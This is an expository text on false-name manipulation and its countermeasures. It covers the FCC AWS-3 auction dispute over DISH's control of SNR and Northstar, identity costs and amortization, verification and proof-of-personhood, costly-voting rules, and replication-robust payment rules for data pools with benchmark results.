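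Tests that compare accounts in pairs need far lower false-alarm rates, because 10,000 accounts form almost 50 million pairs. Suppose each of the 100 false accounts shares an owner with one other account. If the test catches 90% of these pairs and wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million, it finds 90 true matches and about 50 false ones. At one in 100,000, it makes about 500 false matches.

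### Two affiliated bidders in a spectrum auction

A dispute over a US auction of radio licences shows that common control can be hard to judge even when the authorities can read the contracts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held the auction (AWS-3, or Auction 97) in 2014 and 2015. The FCC offered a 25% discount to businesses with annual revenues below 15 million dollars. To keep large companies from collecting the discount through small ones, it counted the revenues of any company that controlled the applicant towards that limit.

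Pillard (2017) sets out the facts in a federal appeals court opinion, *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*. SNR Wireless and Northstar Wireless were formed 14 and 8 days before the application deadline. DISH Network, a television company too large for the discount, indirectly owned 85% of each. The two companies together won 702 of the 1,614 licences with bids of $13.3 billion and claimed discounts of about $3.3 billion.

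SNR and Northstar had disclosed DISH's investment in their applications, and all three companies had agreed to coordinate their bids. The FCC did not find that SNR and Northstar had lacked candour, and it concluded that no auction participant had shown that they had colluded in violation of antitrust law. The dispute was about whether DISH controlled them in practice (de facto control), whatever the formal arrangements.

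The FCC considered six questions about each company: who ran its daily operations, who controlled its staff, whether it could freely use its own facilities, who paid its expenses, who received its profits, and who set its policies. Some contract terms gave SNR and Northstar authority over their own businesses, but the FCC found that other terms left that authority with little practical effect. DISH managed their operations, supplied about 98% of the money for their winning bids, and could veto any salary above $200,000. The companies could borrow no more than $25 million elsewhere.

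In August 2015, the FCC decided that DISH controlled both companies and refused the discounts. The appeals court upheld the finding of control in 2017, though it called the FCC's reasoning about the use of facilities "relatively thin".

The companies argued that FCC staff had previously granted discounts to two small businesses, Denali Spectrum and Salmon PCS, in which large investors also held 85%. The court replied that unexplained staff decisions didn't bind the FCC, and that the arrangements differed. Denali had to build a service in only one area and had ten years before its first loan payment. SNR and Northstar owed billions of dollars and could require DISH to buy them out only during one 30-day window, five years after receiving their licences. The FCC therefore had to judge how the terms worked together, rather than rely on the 85% stake alone.

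The bidding supplied further evidence. In round 238, SNR withdrew a bid that had led since round 77, which made it liable for an 11 million dollar payment. In the next round, Northstar took the lead for the same licence at a price 11 million dollars lower. The switch hurt SNR's other owners but cost the two companies nothing overall. The court found no evidence that SNR and Northstar shared a business that could explain this, and accepted the FCC's view that both were acting as arms of DISH. The companies replied that they had broken no bidding rule. In the VCG example, by contrast, each false name bids as an independent bidder might, so the auctioneer has no such clue.

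The timing of the investigation also mattered. Applicants certified their own eligibility before the auction, and the FCC checked it only afterwards, as Millett (2022) explains in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*. When SNR and Northstar lost the discounts, they bought some of their licences at full price, defaulted on the rest, and made interim payments of about 516 million dollars for the defaults.

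The 2017 ruling had also required the FCC to let the companies try to fix the problem, because the FCC had not given them fair notice that it would refuse them the chance. The companies revised their agreements with DISH, but the FCC again found that DISH controlled the companies. The court upheld that decision in June 2022, more than seven years after the auction.

Vermont National Telephone had meanwhile brought a separate case against Northstar and others under the False Claims Act, which allows private parties to sue on the government's behalf. According to a blog post by the law firm Sidley, *DOJ Continues to Leverage Polansky in Seeking (c)(2)(A) Dismissals*, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. A magistrate judge recommended doing so, relying on the deference that courts owe the department when it seeks such dismissals. The department's *United States' Response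 to Relator's Objections* (2025) answers the telephone company's objections to the recommendation.

The FCC held another auction in 2026, and most of the spectrum on offer was available mainly because of the defaults eleven years earlier. Shortly before the auction began, the FCC settled with SNR, Northstar, DISH and EchoStar on terms that made the amount they would owe depend on the new bids. In July, the FCC (2026) told them that this amount was zero and that SNR and Northstar had no further obligations for the defaults.

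After the original auction, the FCC also rewrote its rules and capped the discounts. Like the cap on stake pools, this cap restrains a large investor only if the regulator counts affiliated applicants as one.

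## Making each identity cost something

A designer who can't tell which accounts share an owner can still make every account costly. A manipulator will then add accounts only until the next one would cost more than it brings in. To set the cost, the designer has to know how much a manipulator gains from each extra account.

### When the next name stops paying

Suppose a project needs all three of its players, and Shapley payments divide 1,000 dollars among their accounts. With one account each, every player receives about 333 dollars. If one player splits her contribution into k essential parts under k names, the formula nk/(n + k − 1) with n = 3 gives a split gain of 3k/(k + 2), so she collects 1,000k/(k + 2) dollars. The table shows what she keeps after paying for every name beyond the first.

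| Names | Total pay | Added by the last name | Left if extra names cost 80 | Left if extra names cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | – | 333 | 333 |
| 2 | 500 | 167 | 420 | 480 |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 440 | 560 |
| 4 | 667 | 67 | 427 | 607 |
| 8 | 800 | 22 | 240 | 660 |
| 9 | 818 | 18 | 178 | 658 |

At 80 dollars a name, she stops at three, because the fourth would add only 67. At 20 dollars, she stops at eight.

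By Burnat and Davidson's general formula, going from k names to k + 1 in a game with n essential players adds (n − 1)/[(n + k − 1)(n + k)] of the pot. This gain shrinks towards zero as k grows, so any positive fee per name eventually stops further splitting. To prevent splitting altogether, the fee must be at least what the second name adds, which is 167 dollars here, or half of an honest player's pay. With 100 essential players, an honest player earns 10 dollars and a second name adds 9.80, so the fee would take almost everything honest players earn.

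A price that makes a second name unprofitable can still leave three names profitable. In the earlier Banzhaf example with three batches of data, two names earned the same as one, but three earned 1/4 more, so using three names is profitable at any price below 1/8 per extra name. The designer therefore has to compare the total gain with the total cost for every possible number of names.

Setting the price of an identity too low can itself do harm. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give an example in which accounts share 10 dollars equally, other people hold three accounts, and each account costs 0.10 dollars. After paying for her accounts, a player keeps 2.40 dollars with one account and 3.80 with two. If the others don't react, she does best with 14 accounts.

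If the other three accounts belong to three people who reason in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which all four people hold 19 names each. Each still receives 2.50 dollars but now spends 1.90 of it on names. Together they spend 7.60 dollars to divide a pot of 10 dollars just as they would have with one name each. If the price is a fee, someone receives that money, but if it is effort, such as solving puzzles, the effort is wasted.

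In some large markets, a small cost per identity is enough to deter false names. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) studies an exchange in which a trader's gain per identity from misreporting shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of identities in the market. Her gain from moving prices is proportional to the share of identities she controls. If identity costs stay above these gains, using false names is unprofitable once the market is large enough.

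### One phone number, several accounts

A manipulator may not pay the official price for each identity. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that require a resource for each account, such as a phone number or an internet address, but let several accounts share one.

Let K be the price of the resource and m the number of accounts it can support. Each account also has a cost c that it can't share, such as the effort of passing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. With a separate resource for each, g accounts cost g(K + c). With sharing, they cost

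K⌈g/m⌉ + gc,

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number. If there is only one kind of resource, sharing saves money whenever m and g are both at least 2. If there are several kinds, sharing can save money only if some resource, when fully used, costs less per account than the cheapest way of getting a single account.

Suppose that in the 1,000-dollar game, a phone number costs 80 dollars and can verify four accounts. The manipulator needs one number even for an honest account, so names two to four cost her nothing extra. A second number brings her to eight names and earns her another 133 dollars, before subtracting its price. A third would bring her to twelve but earn only 57 more, so she stops at eight. The designer's 80-dollar price therefore has the same effect as charging 20 dollars per name.

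Maleki and colleagues apply their formula to Google accounts, using black-market prices from 2013 and 2014. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents. They assume one card could verify five accounts, because most abusive accounts shared a phone number with at least four others. The CAPTCHA and an e-mail address added about half a cent per account.

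A 42-cent SIM card saves the attacker money from the fourth account on, because four codes would cost 56 cents. A defender who assumed one code per account would overestimate a large attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6, or 4.3 if SIM cards cost 14 cents. Actual sales are consistent with attackers using one SIM card for several accounts. The cheapest verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than the 14.6 cents it cost to verify one account by itself. Maleki and colleagues note that sellers may instead have had a cheaper source of numbers.

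The other case is Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, called relays. Tor limits how many relays can share an internet address. In 2023, it raised this limit from two to four and then to eight, because addresses were scarce. Some relays also serve as directories that help users find hidden sites, and Tor assigns this role per relay, regardless of capacity.

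There were 2,814 such directories before the change, so an attacker who wanted to control a quarter of the total had to add 938, which required 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one. The attack became 25% cheaper if an address costs as much as running a relay, and 68% cheaper if it costs twenty times as much. Across the price ratios Maleki and colleagues considered, the reduction ranged from 8% to 72%. The range is wide because they found no documented cost of running a relay. These figures come from a model and don't show that anyone exploited the higher limit.

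### Paying once or paying every month

A manipulator can also spread the cost of an identity over time. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, point out that an identity bought once for K and used for T periods costs K/T per period. If the 1,000-dollar pot pays out every month, a one-off price of 80 dollars comes to 6.67 dollars a month over a year. The manipulator then buys 15 names instead of three.

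A monthly fee solves this problem, but it requires a payment system. The paper proposes a recurring calculation instead, which every identity has to complete by the same deadline in each period. The calculation depends on the identity's own key and on a random number that the system publishes at the start of the period, so nobody can start early or use one result for two identities. The steps must run one after another, so adding processors doesn't speed up a single calculation.

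The fastest known processor is only two to eight times as fast at this as an ordinary or slow machine. Many systems use puzzles that parallel hardware can solve much faster, so specialized equipment can do the work of thousands or even millions of honest devices. Under the new scheme, keeping a million identities active would take about 143,000 processor cores running at once.

Honest participants have to do this work in every period, whether or not anyone is attacking. A computer might have to work for ten seconds every hour, and a phone a third as fast would need thirty seconds. If a network delay makes an honest participant miss the deadline, she is excluded for that period.

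The scheme is better at limiting how many identities are active at once than at making them expensive, because the processing can cost less than one cent per identity per month. This limit may protect a committee that an attacker could take over only with thousands of simultaneous identities. In the 1,000-dollar game, however, a manipulator paying one cent a month per name would keep adding names until reaching about 445.

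### Fees and deposits

A fee is simple, but honest participants have to pay it too. In the three-player game, a fee of 167 dollars per account stops the splitting but takes half of what each honest player earns. The designer can't waive the fee for each person's first account without knowing which accounts those are. Dividing the revenue equally among the accounts doesn't help, because every false name would get its fee back. Fees also link accounts to bank cards or other financial records, and exclude people who have none.

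In *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, Wagman and Conitzer (2014) suggest compensating participants with a coupon that is useless to anyone who already has one. A free museum pass in the holder's name might work, while a gift card would pay manipulators for their extra accounts.

A refundable deposit costs manipulators and honest participants alike only the interest they lose. At 5% interest a year, the deposit would have to be 40,000 dollars for a name to cost 167 dollars a month. Few people could lock up that much to earn 333 dollars a month.

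A smaller deposit can work if the designer can confiscate it. If she catches 10% of false names, a deposit of 1,667 dollars costs a manipulator about 167 dollars per name on average. If she also wrongly accuses 1% of honest participants, those accused lose the full 1,667 dollars, which averages to about 17 dollars per honest participant. Confiscation works only against manipulations that leave evidence, which a random pure split does not.

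### Limits on sharing

The designer can instead limit how many accounts may use one phone number or address. Maleki and colleagues compare such limits with price increases, using the example of an attacker who wants 60 Google accounts when SIM cards cost 42 cents each. The last column shows how much more a single account costs than the attacker pays per account.

| Change | Attacker's total cost | Honest cost of one account | Overestimate |
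|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.38 | 14.6 cents | 1.62 |
| Each account costs 1 cent more | $5.98 | 15.6 cents | 1.56 |
| Each code costs 1 cent more | $5.38 | 15.6 cents | 1.74 |
| Each SIM card costs 1 cent more | $5.50 | 14.6 cents | 1.59 |
| At most four accounts per number | $6.64 | 14.6 cents | 1.32 |
| At most three accounts per number | $8.74 | 14.6 cents | 1.00 |

Raising the price of verification codes hurts only honest people, because the attacker uses SIM cards instead. Limiting each phone number to three accounts removes the benefit of sharing a number among many accounts, and someone with one account on her own number pays nothing extra.

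A limit of three accounts per phone number also burdens honest users. A family with one phone may need more than three, and the system has to keep a record of which accounts share a number. Limits on internet addresses are harder to set because, as Conitzer and Yokoo note, many unrelated users can share one address. A limit strict enough to stop a manipulator from opening several accounts would also exclude some of these users.

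### Checking only some identities

Identity checks don't have to cover everyone. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) proposes collecting all the votes or bids first, then checking only the identities that could have changed the result. The procedure removes anyone who doesn't respond and starts again with those who remain.

Conitzer and Yokoo explain that checking identities works exactly when the designer checks at least two in every group that might be one person profiting from false names. A manipulator can answer truthfully for one of her names, but if the designer asks about two, she has to stay silent for at least one. In the VCG auction where a bidder saved 2 by splitting her bid, the auctioneer would have to check both winning names.

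In a majority vote, the designer checks enough of the winning side's voters to outnumber the losing side. She checks 11 of A's voters if A leads by 90 votes to 10, but 50 if A leads by 51 to 49. More voters therefore lose some privacy in close elections, even when nobody has cheated.

The procedure also treats honest people as false names if they refuse to identify themselves. If three of A's 50 selected voters refuse, A drops to 48 votes and B takes the lead. The designer then checks all 49 of B's voters, and if they all respond, B wins an election that A should have won.

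How many checks the designer can skip depends on the mechanism. If the pool pays Shapley values and has three or more accounts, all of them essential, any two could belong to one person who gained by splitting, so the designer has to check every account.

### One account per person

A proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without revealing which one. Asking for an official identity number would be simpler, but Conitzer and Yokoo argue that this would cause most internet services to lose their users. A CAPTCHA shows at most that a person is present, and the same person can solve another one to open a second account. Researchers also tried to design memory tests that people could pass only once, but the results were far too unreliable for practical use.

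One alternative is a pseudonym party, where people receive credentials by turning up in person. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. People don't have to give their names, but those who are ill, live far away or have to work that day may be unable to attend. Participants can also use a credential for years, or sell it.

Another method uses social networks. A manipulator can easily connect her false accounts to each other, but strangers are less likely to accept them as friends. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule that starts from accounts known to be genuine and excludes any account connected to them only through a small group of others. That group can be as large as the largest number of people who might plausibly conspire. The rule excludes some honest people with few connections, and it requires the designer to see who knows whom.

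Proof of personhood works better for elections than for data pools, where the participants are often organizations. A hospital with 200 employees could have 200 real people open accounts and divide its records among those accounts.

### Voting when extra votes cost something

Even a small cost per identity can greatly change what voting rules can achieve. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) showed that if extra votes are free, the best false-name-proof rule for two alternatives that treats both alike is to choose an alternative if everyone votes for it and otherwise flip a coin, even if only one voter in a hundred dissents.

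Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each person vote once for free and charge c for each extra vote, where a victory for her favourite is worth 1 to her. If both alternatives have at least one vote, the best rule gives the leader a winning probability of

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote wins with a probability of 65%, a lead of two with 80%, a lead of three with 95%, and a lead of four for certain. An extra vote never raises the probability by more than 0.15, so it is never worth its cost. Under majority rule, one vote can turn a tie into a certain victory, which is worth 0.5.

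The rule leaves the result to chance only if the lead is below 1/(2c). If c is 0.01, a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win. When each voter is equally likely to prefer either alternative, the lead is below 50 in about 38% of elections with 10,000 voters, but in only about 4% of elections with a million. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

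The cost c is measured relative to what the voter has at stake. If an extra account costs 10 dollars, c is 0.01 for someone who would pay 1,000 dollars for her side to win, but only 0.0001 for a company with 100,000 dollars at stake. The designer therefore has to set the rule for the voter with the most at stake.

The rule is also weaker when fake accounts can share a resource, such as a phone number. Wagman and Conitzer's 2014 paper extends the rule to any pattern of identity costs. Suppose a voter's first extra account requires a new phone number and costs 0.10, while each further account on that number costs 0.01. If every extra account cost 0.10, an alternative leading by 20 votes to 10 could win with certainty. With the shared number, the best rule can choose it with a probability of only 60%, because someone could have bought the ten extra votes cheaply.

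Voters can also share the cost of extra votes. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and c is 0.15. If A's two supporters each cast one extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. To prevent this, each vote must change the chance of winning by less as the number of possible partners grows. If c is 0.1 and each voter prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds, the best rule that resists such groups chooses the minority's favourite in at least 40% of very large elections.

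## Paying for data so that false names gain little

A fee high enough to stop splitting can take a large part of what honest contributors earn. A data pool can instead change its payment rule so that extra names bring in less. Researchers have proposed several such rules, but most deal with either copying or pure splits, not both.

### Paying less for similar data

If two sellers, A and B, have identical data, A can raise its Shapley share from 1/2 to 2/3 by submitting a copy from a second account. Agarwal and colleagues call a payment rule ε-robust to replication if copying never raises a seller's total pay by more than ε. Their rule multiplies each account's Shapley payment by a factor that shrinks as the account's data grows more similar to other accounts' data.

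Suppose the factor halves an account's pay for every other account with the same data. If A and B each use one account, each has a Shapley share of 1/2 and receives half of that, or 1/4. If A adds a copy, each of the three accounts has a Shapley share of 1/3 and receives a quarter of that, or 1/12. A's two accounts together receive 1/6, less than the 1/4 A would receive with one.

This protection costs honest sellers money, because half the revenue goes unpaid even when neither A nor B has copied anything. A's copy also cuts B's pay from 1/4 to 1/12, so a spiteful seller can do a lot of damage at little cost. If the pool scales up the payments to hand out all the revenue, A can again get 2/3 by copying.

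*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* describes a "Robust Shapley value" that shrinks the Shapley weights themselves. Only the Shapley value meets all four of Shapley's fairness conditions, so any other rule must give up at least one. This rule gives up the condition that payments add up to the full value, so it too leaves money undistributed.

### Charging every account for the model

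Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, object that the similarity discount lowers honest sellers' pay. In their market, every participant both sells data and buys the resulting model. Each account deposits the price of a perfect model and is refunded for any improvement it didn't receive. The rest goes into a pool for the data providers, so a second account has to buy the model again.

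The market divides the pot in proportion to Shapley values, but it measures a group's value differently from the earlier examples. If G(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of group S, the group's value is

v(S) = G(S) + Σ [G(S) − G(j)],

where the sum runs over the members j of S. The extra terms count how much each member gains over the model it could have trained alone.

Suppose hospitals A and B can each reach 60% accuracy alone and 90% together, and accuracy costs $100 a point. Each pays $3,000 for its 30-point improvement and receives half of the $6,000 pot, so both break even. If A enters a copy of its data from a second account, three accounts pay $3,000 each, and A pays $6,000 of the $9,000 pot. A's two accounts together have half of the total Shapley value, so they receive $4,500. A loses $1,500, which goes to B. If the Shapley values were based on accuracy alone, copying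 would have raised A's share from 50% to 56%.

Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that copying never pays in this market under four assumptions: copies don't change the model, extra data never makes it worse, accuracy has an upper limit, and data adds at least as much to a large collection as to a small one. The last assumption is strange for a proof about copying, since Shapley payments mainly reward copying when data overlaps. They note that this assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and the hospital example confirms this.

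The fee does not deter copying, however, if the copier doesn't need the model. Suppose A and B have the same data, which already gives them 80% accuracy, and a third participant, C, has no useful data. Only C pays, so the whole pot is its $8,000. Under the market's formula, A receives $2,667 if it is honest and $3,333 if it adds a copy. Neither of A's accounts pays a fee, because the model doesn't improve on the accuracy A already has.

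The paper's test used participants who did need each other. One had images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8, the other had 2 and 8, and the model had to recognize all three digits. When the second participant added as many as four copies of itself, its combined share stayed equal to the honest participant's. With ordinary Shapley values, its combined share rose with each copy.

### Measuring variety instead of accuracy

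A data pool may have no agreed test for measuring accuracy. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, value a dataset by its variety instead. They measure variety by the volume of the data matrix X, which has one row per example and one column per feature, and define volume as the square root of the determinant of XᵀX. The volume is larger when the examples point in more directions and lie further from the origin.

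Plain volume rewards copying. The two examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a volume of 1, and submitting each twice raises it to 2. Further copies raise it without limit.

Xu and colleagues therefore divide the space of possible examples into small cubes and replace all the examples in a cube with a single one, such as their average. Additional examples in the same cube then add little credit, and in one setting the total gain from any amount of copying is about 10%. Wider cubes give stronger protection but treat more distinct examples as the same. Setting the credit for extra examples too low undervalues honest datasets that happen to contain similar examples.

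This protects against padding within one dataset, but not against false names. If the pool values each account's dataset separately, two accounts with the same data collect its value twice. If it instead calculates Shapley payments from the robust volume of the combined data, a copy under a second account again raises A's share to about 2/3, because the copy adds a player but barely changes the total.

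Volume doesn't stop pure splits either. Three examples that point in perpendicular directions have a volume of 1 together, but any two of them have a volume of 0. If A owns two of them and B owns one, the game is the same as the speech translation game, and A gains by using two accounts.

Variety is also a rough guide to usefulness. In 500 random comparisons of equally large datasets by Xu and colleagues, the dataset with the larger volume gave the smaller prediction error more than half the time for data with up to ten features, though at the low end this was not much better than chance. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, points out that volume ignores labels and so can't measure their quality.

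### Paying for each example

Pure splits need a different remedy. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call them shell company attacks, after firms that exist only on paper. Their remedy relies on an axiom they call faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other data is divided into groups.

Only one payment rule satisfies both faithfulness and versions of Shapley's four conditions: useless data earns nothing, equivalent groups earn the same, values add up across tasks, and payments add up to the total. The rule calculates the Shapley value of each example and pays each group the sum of its examples' values, so dividing the examples among more accounts doesn't change the total they earn.

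In the speech translation game, if each resource counts as one example, A receives 2/3 whether it uses one account or two. The rule removes the reward for splitting by paying an honest A what it would have earned with two accounts, which lowers B's share from 1/2 to 1/3. Like Yokoo and colleagues' similar rule for skills, it can still reward owners for hiding part of what they have.

Lee and colleagues also show when splitting pays under the ordinary rule, which treats each group as one player. Let U(s) be the average performance with s randomly drawn examples. Splitting a group raises its expected pay if

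U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

for every s. In words, each additional example adds less than the one before, or at any rate the amount added changes in such a way that its drops keep getting smaller.

This explains the two earlier examples with four units of data. When the model was worth 6, 9, 11 and 12, the units added 6, 3, 2 and 1. These gains fell by 3, 1 and 1, and splitting made money. When the model was worth 5, 9, 12 and 12, the units added 5, 4, 3 and 0. These gains fell by 1, 1 and 3, and splitting lost money. Model performance often improves quickly at first and then levels off gradually, the pattern that makes splitting profitable.

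To test their rule, Lee and colleagues trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the logos of Google, Sprite, Vodafone and Starbucks, with 30 images per brand. They divided royalties according to how much each brand's images helped the model produce 20 images for a given prompt. They then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, without changing any of the images. Under the ordinary rule, Google's and Sprite's combined shares rose substantially, and each brand ended up with more than Vodafone even when the prompt asked for a Vodafone logo. The shares hardly changed under the faithful rule.

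That was a single run, because one sample of the calculation took nearly 30 hours. The stable shares follow from the theorem, so the run mainly shows that the ordinary rule is vulnerable on a realistic task and that a rough estimate of the faithful rule is steady enough to use. Valuing every example separately takes a lot of computation, but Lee and colleagues' method directly estimates the sum of the values in a group. For a group that holds a fixed fraction of the data, the number of models the method needs grows only slightly faster than the number of examples.

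Their rule still rewards copying, as they acknowledge, and they suggest removing duplicates first. They also consider someone who only copies other people's best examples. Shapley and unscaled Banzhaf payments would give her half the value of a single original. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) gives the original's whole value to its creator and pays the copier only for any improvement she adds, however many copies she makes. A pool can use this rule only if it knows who had the data first.

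### Grouping copies before paying

Burnat and Davidson design a payment rule that removes duplicates. Their quotient semivalues apply the Shapley value, or any other semivalue, to groups of matching data instead of to accounts. In the earlier marketplace example, store A's records were worth $14,000 and store B's $16,000. If A submits its records from two accounts, ordinary Shapley payments give it $16,000. The new rule works as follows.

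1. It compares the submitted examples and links those that appear to be the same, for instance because their cosine similarity is above some threshold. Each of A's records is linked to its copy.
2. Examples that are connected by links, directly or through a chain, form a cluster. For simplicity, treat all of A's records as one cluster and all of B's as another.
3. Each cluster gets a representative, which is the data that the rule will use for training. It might keep one version of each duplicate, keep a fixed number of examples, or keep everything but limit the cluster's total weight. Without this step, ten copies could still pull the model towards A's data.
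4. The rule trains models on different combinations of the representatives and calculates a semivalue for each cluster. A's cluster is worth $14,000 and B's $16,000, as if A had been honest.
5. It divides each cluster's payment among the accounts in it. With equal shares, A's two accounts get $7,000 each.

If φₖ is the value of cluster k and aᵢₖ is account i's share of it, the account receives Σ aᵢₖφₖ over all clusters.

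Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulation gains nothing if it leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and if, within every cluster, the manipulator's accounts together get the same share as her single honest account would. Her pay is the sum, over all clusters, of her share times the cluster's value, so it stays the same when the shares and values do.

The second condition is easy to violate. If A and B have identical data, all their accounts are put in one cluster. With equal shares, A's second account raises its share of the cluster from 1/2 to 2/3, just as it would without clustering. In general, a participant with h accounts in a cluster with g honest ones gets h/(g + h) of the cluster's share, instead of the 1/(g + 1) it would get with one account.

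Dividing by the number of distinct examples that each account owns can avoid this, but the pool needs a fixed rule for who owns an example that several accounts submitted. Counting everything an account submits would reward copies.

When the conditions don't hold exactly, Burnat and Davidson limit the gain by the sum of four terms:

- *Allocation leakage.* The manipulator's accounts take a larger share of a cluster than one account would, as in the case of identical data.
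- *Escaped clusters.* An altered copy looks new, so it forms its own cluster and earns a separate payment.
- *Drift.* The original cluster's value changes because the manipulation altered its representative or something elsewhere in the game.
- *Estimation error.* The pool estimates values from a sample of combinations. If there are K clusters and every estimate is within η of the true value, this adds at most 2Kη. With six clusters and errors of up to $50, that is $600.

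The limit doesn't cover manipulations that merge several of the provider's own clusters into one. It also applies only to unscaled payments, so a pool that rescales Banzhaf values to a fixed budget needs further conditions. And because it concerns only payments, copies can still distort the final model if the pool trains it on everything it received.

The repairs so far compare as follows.

| Repair | Copies under other names | Pure splits | Main drawback |
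|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity discount | Stops exact copies | No protection if the parts differ | Honest sellers with similar data lose pay |
| Fee for the model | Stops them if the copier needs the model | Not covered by the proof | Every seller has to be a buyer |
| Robust volume | Stops only padding within a dataset | No protection | Ignores labels |
| Sum over single examples | No protection | Stops them | Expensive to calculate |
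| Clusters of accounts | Stops the copies it recognizes | Needs evidence of ownership | Wrong links can help manipulators |

### What the benchmark measured

Burnat and Davidson tested payment rules in DataMarket-Gym, their benchmark of simulated data markets. In the main experiment, eight providers each supply 60 examples of artificial data with four classes and 24 features. A standard classifier learns from the data, and its accuracy on separate examples determines the data's value. The table gives the average split gain under a wider range of payment rules.

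| Payment rule | Pure split into three | Copying with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Beta-Shapley, a semivalue with adjustable weights | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Banzhaf, unscaled | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Shapley on clusters, by similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley on clusters, by true owner | 1.00 | 0.96 |

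Clustering by similarity stops only the copying. Near-copies gave almost the same results as exact copies. The copying result also held with six providers and with classes that were easier or harder to tell apart. In these tests, the gain was between 1.69 and 1.81 without clustering and between 0.92 and 0.99 with it.

Under ordinary Shapley payments, pure splits multiplied a provider's payment by 1.37 with two names, 1.60 with three and 1.78 with four. The formula for essential data predicts factors of 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 for eight providers, so overlap between the datasets removes much of the gain, but far from all of it.

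Unscaled Banzhaf payments did well against both manipulations without any clustering, so they might suit a pool that can leave part of its revenue undistributed better than the more complicated rule. They can still reward a three-way split in some games. The benchmark didn't measure scaled Banzhaf payments, which can reward both copying and splitting.

In principle, clusters could stop pure splits too. If each cluster contained a single example and its copies, and the pool paid accounts for the examples they owned, moving an example to another account would change nothing. The benchmark uses coarser clusters that keep each account's data together, so four honest providers form four clusters, and a three-way split raises the number to six. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two repairs by first merging copies and then paying each group the sum of its examples' Shapley values, as Lee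 and colleagues do. They haven't tested the combination, and the computation it requires would grow with the number of distinct examples.

### Wrong links can be worse than no defence

Burnat and Davidson also started from perfect knowledge of who owned what and added two types of error: missed links, which separate one provider's data, and wrong links, which join data from different providers. The manipulator submitted near-copies, and the rule divided each cluster's payment equally. Without any clustering, the gain was 1.71.

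| Wrong links | Split gain with no missed links | Split gain with 40% missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 2.03 |
| 40% | 2.46 | 2.50 |

With 20% wrong links, the manipulator does better than if the pool had no defence, because the rule divides pay equally within each cluster. As wrong links accumulate, more providers end up in one large cluster, and the rule turns into equal pay per account. Equal pay per account gives the manipulator a gain of 2.40, close to the figures in the last row. Failing to detect links is less dangerous, since a rule that misses every link pays accounts as it would with no defence.

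Honest providers suffer as well. As wrong links rose from 0% to 40%, the measured distance between actual payments and payments based on true ownership rose from 0.015 to 0.32.

Dividing payment by the number of examples each account owns, instead of equally, reduces the gain from false names. In a second set of runs with 20% wrong links, it cut the gain from 1.80 to 1.38 for near-copies and from 1.82 to 0.84 for pure splits. In these simulations, the account that owned each example was always known, which is often not the case in real pools.

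### Choosing a threshold before deployment

Burnat and Davidson's check for a safe range of similarity thresholds needs a sample of the data, a guess about how manipulators will alter their copies, and a simulation of how honest providers' data is distributed.

The lowest acceptable threshold is the larger of two numbers. One is the similarity that only 10% of honest pairs from the same class exceed. The other is the lowest threshold at which fewer than 10% of the simulated clusters mix data from different owners. This second number limits how often chains of links join different owners' data in one cluster.

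The highest acceptable threshold is the similarity that 90% of the altered copies still reach. If this is below the lowest acceptable threshold, or only just above it, the pool shouldn't cluster by similarity. It should use better evidence of origin or go back to paying accounts.

They applied the check to four public collections, with four providers and 50 examples each.

| Data | Acceptable thresholds | Gain from near-copies without clustering | Gain within that range |
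|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.88–1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| AG News (articles) | 0.84–0.92 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.78–0.92 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 0.78–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A threshold of 0.95 was safe for the photographs but left a gain of 1.92 for the film reviews. This difference comes more from scale than from the type of data. The photographs' embeddings were about 28 times as long as the reviews', so the same amount of noise changed their direction far less. Other embeddings or alterations would require recalculating the range.

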